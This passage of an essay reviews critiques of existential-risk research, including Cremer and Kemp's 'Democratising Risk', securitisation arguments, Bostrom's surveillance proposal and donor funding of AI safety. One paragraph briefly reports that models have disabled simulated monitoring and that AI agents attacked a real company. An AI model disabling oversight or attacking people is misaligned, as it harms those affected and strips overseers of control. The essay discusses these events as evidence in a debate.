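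The centres therefore no longer lead this debate. They supplied several of its concepts before 2023 and now contribute mainly detail and trained people. That role could still matter a great deal, because most of the 2026 proposals are vague about enforcement. If companies promise to delay a training run, for example, someone has to work out how outsiders could verify the delay. Firms that rent out computers could confirm how much computing power a developer uses, as Heim and Koessler suggested, but checking a company that owns its data centres would require a different method.

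The centres have little influence over whether governments will agree to any such check. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that Burnham's government would seek common international safeguards before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports using the G20 presidency to seek such safeguards but warns that Britain needs both the United States and China. In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

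## The dispute over funding, values and who speaks for humanity

The trade unions and campaign groups that criticised the Bletchley summit were outside the field, but a more detailed criticism had already come from inside it. Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER agreed that human extinction deserved serious study. But in *Democratising Risk*, which appeared at the end of 2021, they argued that the field's main approach rested on values few people share, and that its advice could make some catastrophes more likely. Later critics looked at the field's donors, and at what governments might do to people in the name of saving humanity.

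One part of the complaint is older than the centres. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) discussed fears that physics experiments might cause a disaster. It objected that the people running the laboratories chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists used personal standards to judge how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable. The public and risk specialists might have accepted less.

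### Values inside a definition

Cremer and Kemp call the field's original approach "techno-utopian" and find three beliefs in it. Transhumanists see value in exploring forms of life beyond the human, with far longer lives or greater intelligence. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they count an extra happy person as a gain, no matter who that person is or when they live. Strong longtermists think people sometimes have a duty to choose whatever they expect to be best for the very distant future. Few researchers accept every part of this approach, and Cremer and Kemp present it as a simplified type that fits some authors better than others.

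The three beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that existential risks include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest possible level of productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a fair society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite one survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. Another, from 2007, found that 90 per cent of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men. Neither survey asked existential-risk researchers what they believed, so the figures are weak evidence of how common these beliefs are in the field.

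Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* looks more neutral because it refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential without specifying what that potential is. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then use a "Long Reflection" to decide what it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that people need some idea of what they are protecting before they can tell whether it is safe. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not.

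The objection has less force against efforts to prevent extinction, because extinction rules out almost every future that anyone could want. Cremer and Kemp accept this and suggest separating the scientific study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethical questions of why extinction would be bad and which kinds of society are worth protecting. A climate scientist could then estimate how many people a volcanic winter would kill without taking a position on the moral importance of future generations.

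Much of the practical advice can be justified without the disputed values. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill a tenth of Britain's 69 million people from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent over ten years. On average, it saves 6,900 lives. If the government values each life saved at £2 million, the programme is worth almost £14 billion, even if people born later count for nothing. This kind of reasoning could support most of what CSER asked of the House of Lords in 2021. Longtermism makes a difference when an adviser has to say how much more the government should do, or whether it should spend the money on a danger that is less likely but harder to recover from.

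### Very large numbers and speculative dangers

For those decisions, the original approach relies on expected value, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Cremer and Kemp take an example from Bostrom, who supposed a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people will exist in the future, which gives an expected 10^52 people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20, a change far too small to measure, would then be worth 10^32 lives, more than any possible benefit to people alive today.

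Philosophers call one result of such reasoning Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for their wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but by strict calculation they should hand it over, because the reward is so large that even a minute chance of it outweighs the loss. According to Cremer and Kemp, researchers usually reply that the probability of dangers such as advanced AI is not minute. If so, the argument hardly depends on the enormous numbers. The reply also leaves open what to do about dangers that really are very unlikely.

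Critics also object to how the field ranks risks. Its best-known books cover hazards one by one and focus on whether each could kill everyone. Disaster specialists also study who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and what harm the response might do. A moderate volcanic eruption in the wrong place could cut essential networks and do more damage than a larger one elsewhere, but a researcher who looks only for supervolcanoes would miss it. Cremer and Kemp think the search for a single hazard that could kill everyone favours AI over climate change, because nobody can yet rule out an imagined AI disaster, whereas data limit what climate scientists can plausibly claim.

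CSER researchers had already published alternatives, including a 2018 scheme by Avin and others, but Cremer and Kemp say these had little effect on the field. In May 2021, they found 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, and 24 of a different alternative from 2018. These totals exaggerate the gap because the older papers had had much longer to collect citations, but the yearly difference is still large. Bostrom's two papers averaged about 39 citations a year each, and the newer one about eight.

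Ord himself wrote in 2020 that his case for existential risk from AI was more speculative than his case for any other major risk, but the complaint about AI looks weaker now than when Cremer and Kemp made it. Researchers have since watched models disable simulated monitoring, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. These events are evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes, but they do not establish the probability of extinction, so they cannot settle whether AI deserves more money than climate change.

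Cremer and Kemp also asked why researchers who feared new technology so rarely proposed to stop it. The usual answer was that nobody could, and that governments should speed up protective technologies instead. Cremer and Kemp thought this too fatalistic, and pointed to the 1976 treaty against military modification of the weather, which seems to have discouraged further research. They noticed that the field was more willing to restrict dangerous biology than AI. Support for restricting AI has since grown somewhat. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Tallinn signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and by 2026 the head of a leading AI company wanted the law to slow development.

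### Emergencies and votes

Attempts to prevent a catastrophe can do harm. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp argue that its provisions broadly underpin the American surveillance network. Fear of a sudden nuclear war is why the president can order a nuclear attack alone. Cremer and Kemp expect the threat of extinction to be an even better excuse, since few freedoms seem important by comparison. They also cite a study which found that more people died after natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even allowing for the size of the disaster. But the cause could run the other way, because a government that is already coping badly may seek more powers.

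To give more people a say, Cremer and Kemp propose bringing in researchers from more backgrounds, surveying the public about the far future, and having assemblies of ordinary citizens examine policies before governments adopt them. The people who bear a risk would then help decide whether to take it. Cremer and Kemp also expect voters to reject extreme proposals, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a minute improvement in the chance of a distant utopia.

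Cremer and Kemp also argue that varied groups reason better. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled problem-solvers with different methods. Each method gets stuck at a different point, so one person can often continue where another has stopped, and a varied group can outperform a group of similar experts who are individually better. However, everyone in the model agrees on what a good solution is. The result therefore supports bringing more disciplines into the study of how a pandemic spreads, but it does not help a group choose between liberty and safety, which is the sort of choice Cremer and Kemp most want the public to make.

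Democracy also offers uncertain protection, since both of their American examples of excessive power come from a democracy. They acknowledge that existing democracies are deeply imperfect and put more hope in deliberation than in elections alone. Members of an assembly on engineered pandemics would need to understand the threat, but a detailed briefing could contain information that biologists try to keep from spreading. People not yet born also cannot attend an assembly, which is why Jones and colleagues wanted Parliament to represent them.

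### Pressure on the authors, and the replies

In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that disagreeing with some of the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting", and that she and Kemp had written the paper hoping to make room for other approaches. The two have also said that senior scholars privately warned them that criticising leading figures could cost them money from the movement's donors.

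Cremer and Kemp did not name these people, so outsiders cannot hear their account. Some of the public evidence suggests a more open field. Cremer and Kemp thanked almost two dozen reviewers, published under the names of the two founding centres, and criticised the most famous person at one of them. Kemp continued to work at CSER. But a warning can deter people even if nobody is punished, and researchers in less secure positions may have dropped similar papers.

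The published replies were often more about effective altruism as a movement than about the argument over risk. In February 2023 the podcast Critiques of EA (2023) interviewed both authors about how the movement could make decisions more democratically. Its notes link to a later post, "The EA community does not own its donors' money", which opposed some of Cremer's proposals. *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* suggested carrying out her recommendations. The point about ownership is fair for charity, since donors may normally choose what to support, but it does not settle who should advise a government on risks that everyone will bear.

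A better reply to the paper is that the centres' official advice had already moved away from the approach it criticised. CSER's evidence to the Lords, eleven months earlier, was about weak systems and global justice and contained no calculation of future lives. Cremer and Kemp were criticising the field's most influential books and papers, and were largely right about those, but their objections apply less to what the centres sent to Parliament.

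### Security for whom?

Some researchers wanted to treat extinction as a security problem. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a policy framework for states and global institutions to protect humankind as a whole from human-made dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023) answered him in a critical article also called *Existential security*. Tom Hobson worked at CSER and Olaf Corry at the University of Leeds, so this criticism, too, came partly from inside the field.

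They draw on a theory of "securitisation". On this theory, a leader who presents something as a threat to a valued object's survival can justify measures that people would normally reject. The object is usually a nation. Hobson and Corry see three difficulties in replacing it with humanity:

- People differ greatly in how exposed they are to a danger and how much they did to cause it, and talk of a single humanity can hide this.
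- A threat is direct and may pass, but a risk is a possibility that never quite disappears, so measures against risks can spread and become permanent.
- No world government exists, so powerful states would probably do the protecting and might mistake their own interests for everyone's.

One case in Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world" is "easy nukes", a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. He described stopping every possible user by requiring everyone to wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI and human "freedom officers" would monitor the output and could send drones or police. Bostrom presented this as what safety might require if such a technology existed, and he recognised that it might not be desirable. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published the essay in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a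 talk with over 2.5 million views.

All of Hobson and Corry's objections apply to this scheme. In some scenarios, Bostrom wrote, the system would have to exist before the dangerous invention did, so governments would watch everyone because of a risk that nobody had yet identified. If one officer could watch 100 people with the help of AI, covering 8 billion people in three daily shifts would take 240 million officers, more than the population of Brazil. Only states could run such an organisation, and states are also the most likely to own the weapons in another of his cases, where one power can destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. Surveillance of individuals would not prevent such an attack. Bostrom relied on stronger global governance to do that, but someone would still have to control the global body.

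An earlier proposal by Bostrom illustrates the objection about power even better. In 2002 he argued that if a country went ahead with a technology that could destroy the biosphere, and no treaty controlled it, other countries would have to regard this as aggression and might be justified in striking first. Only a few countries could carry out such a strike, and they would decide for themselves whether it was justified.

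The same reasoning is much weaker against most of what the centres have asked governments to do. Britain's guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, suspends no rights, and ministers can withdraw it. Large AI developers may dislike having to report their training runs, but a court can review the requirement. Hobson and Corry's warning is therefore most useful when a proposal calls for permanent or secret powers, and when those who would hold the powers also decide whether the danger is real. Hobson and Corry do not offer a different way to control hazards that cross borders. Sears's framework also included mutual restraint, which would bind powerful states as well as weak ones.

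### How the AI safety community grows

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues then at Princeton studied the people behind many of these ideas and published an ethnography, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in 2024. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the work began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving large sums to the field. She had been meeting members of this community for years while studying at Berkeley, and wanted to know how so much money would affect a small, close-knit group.

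The researchers looked at four activities, listed in UC Santa Cruz's (2025) notice of a talk by Ahmed. The first is building a community online, through web forums and career advice. A student interested in AI can find reading, friends and a career plan in the same place. In an interview on Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed named *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* as part of a shared canon. Many members had studied computing, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy.

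The second activity is forecasting, in which members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. This gives others a reason to treat the work as urgent. Members also write research papers and post many of them on forums without peer review, so that others can build on them within days. Finally, donors hold competitions with cash prizes for work on questions they choose, which attract newcomers and show them what the community thinks is important. These activities reinforce one another, since a forecast may suggest a research question, and a good answer on a forum or in a competition may lead to a job.

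The conclusions may still be right. Physicists also share a canon, recommend one another for jobs and circulate papers before review. But people who learned from the same books and depend on the same reputations may repeat one another's mistakes. Ahmed's paper has a similar weakness. It appeared in a special issue on power in AI, and one of the editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had helped review each other's work. She and her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, arranged this because many of the papers had struggled elsewhere. Metcalf said that reviewers at computing venues had discouraged authors from writing about power.

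The ethnography's design suits studying how the community forms and recruits, but is poorly suited to measuring its effect on governments, because the researchers did not trace particular decisions or compare officials who had met these ideas with officials who had not. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further than the evidence allows when it cites the ethnography and describes this culture as driving much of today's research and policymaking. Frazier (2024) was more careful in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. He discussed an AI policy plan by a group of US senators that included a section on guarding against risks but made the news for its focus on innovation.

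There is firmer evidence that policymakers adopted the language of extinction risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue*, note that the president of the European Commission echoed the one-sentence statement on extinction when she addressed the European Parliament. They add that a year later Yoshua Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice. But Bengio was already one of the world's most famous computer scientists, and the Commission would have had good reason to choose him even if no forum or prize competition had existed.

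Émile Torres, who belonged to this community for ten years before becoming a critic of it, argues with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that a bundle of beliefs, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, helps explain why companies are trying to build human-level AI at all. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation. Two of DeepMind's founders did come from these circles. If Torres is right, the field helped create the danger that it now warns governments about. But nobody can test what would have happened without these beliefs, and a program as popular as ChatGPT would probably have attracted large investments from people who had never heard of them.

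### The donors

A few rich people have paid for much of the field. The table gives the sums that Cremer and Kemp counted up to December 2021. Most of them came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The last three rows are totals by subject and may include grants listed above them.

| Donor | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, at its start | $10 million |
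| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency | A Future of Life Institute programme on AI safety | $25 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | Over $14 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington | $55 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Global catastrophic risks | Over $37 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Biosecurity and pandemics | $99 million |
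| Open Philanthropy | Risks from AI, not all of them existential | $196 million |

The largest commitment to the Oxford institute came in 2018, when Open Philanthropy approved up to about £13.4 million. This was worth about $17.5 million at the time, more than the table's total of just over $14 million, so the institute may not have received all of it. Universities also found money elsewhere. The Leverhulme Trust, an old British charity with no special interest in extinction, gave £10 million for the AI centre in Cambridge.

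These figures are good evidence that the groups depended on their main donors. A group whose main donor left would have had to shrink or quickly find another, as grant-holders discovered when FTX collapsed. Staff at the Oxford institute also thought a donor could influence the university, since they asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor on the institute's behalf. The money probably affected which subjects people studied too, because AI received five times as much as the general category of catastrophic risk.

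There is much less evidence on whether donors distorted the findings. A good test would compare how equally qualified researchers with and without the donors' money answer the same question, such as how likely an engineered pandemic is. No such comparison has settled the matter. There are examples of independence. GovAI published Ord's argument that its favoured threshold for regulation might stop working, and Cremer and Kemp wrote their paper at centres that these donors supported.

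The examples do not rule out that donors influence the field through their choice of whom to fund. They may choose people who already agree with them, which makes those who disagree less likely to work in the field, even if nobody changes a conclusion. Some recipients may hardly notice. Ahmed found computer science professors who had used FTX money to free themselves from a semester's teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant.

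### Fellows in Washington

The same donors have funded policy fellows as well as research. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which says it aims to bring expertise on new technology into government, placed the fellows. Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views of the future this left room for.

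Metcalf did not explain his figure. If a fellow costs $150,000 a year, the money would pay for about 65 people. That is a small share of the thousands who work for Congress, but a large share of those who understand AI. Legislators need people with this knowledge, and scientific societies have sent them fellows since the 1970s. The worry is greater with AI fellows because the donors also have views about what the law should say, and a fellow who hopes for a career in the field has a reason not to disappoint them.

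As with GovAI's former fellows, the placements are easier to count than their effects. A critic would have to show that a fellow changed a bill, and that a specialist with different backing would have given different advice. In the meantime, an office could publish who pays each fellow, keep fellows away from decisions that affect their funders, and recruit them from programmes with different donors.

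### The distance from universities

By 2026, some people who worried about AI were asking whether the field had become too closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers on existential AI risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, avoiding its burdens but perhaps losing some of its strengths. Universities produced many of the basic methods of machine learning, and less than a decade ago a professor could still train a language model on a handful of chips. The largest models now cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so researchers who want to examine them often need a company's help.

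The Oxford institute's dealings with its faculty show why researchers might prefer to work elsewhere. But peer review, though slow, brings in readers who owe the author nothing. A reader who replied to Transformer thought that people who write mainly for one another also lose the ability to address anyone else. They complained about unexplained technical papers and abstract calculations about billions of future lives, and thought climate scientists had done better at making their research understandable. This criticism is fair to many forum posts but fits CSER's evidence to the Lords less well, since that evidence left out such calculations.

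*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of practice in response to problems that Ahmed and colleagues described. Researchers would have to document their methods, publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems, so that outsiders could check claims that now rest largely on trust and reputation. A strict duty to publish would conflict with the field's advice on dangerous information. For instance, a team that found a reliable way to make a model help with biological weapons should not release the materials that would prove its claim. An independent reviewer could examine such results in private, but the field would have to agree on who counts as independent.

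The centres have also become somewhat more varied. CSER's second biological scan drew on experts from many more countries than its first, and Sundaram and Hobson have both used positions there to criticise the field's habits. Little of this was a response to Cremer and Kemp, because the second scan came out before their paper and Sundaram's questions grew out of her own research on laboratories. Nearly all of the new participants are experts. There is little sign that any centre has submitted its recommendations to an assembly of ordinary citizens before taking them to ministers, as Cremer and Kemp wanted. Such an assembly could advise without having the citizens' veto that Jones and colleagues rejected, and a centre would need no one's permission to fund one.
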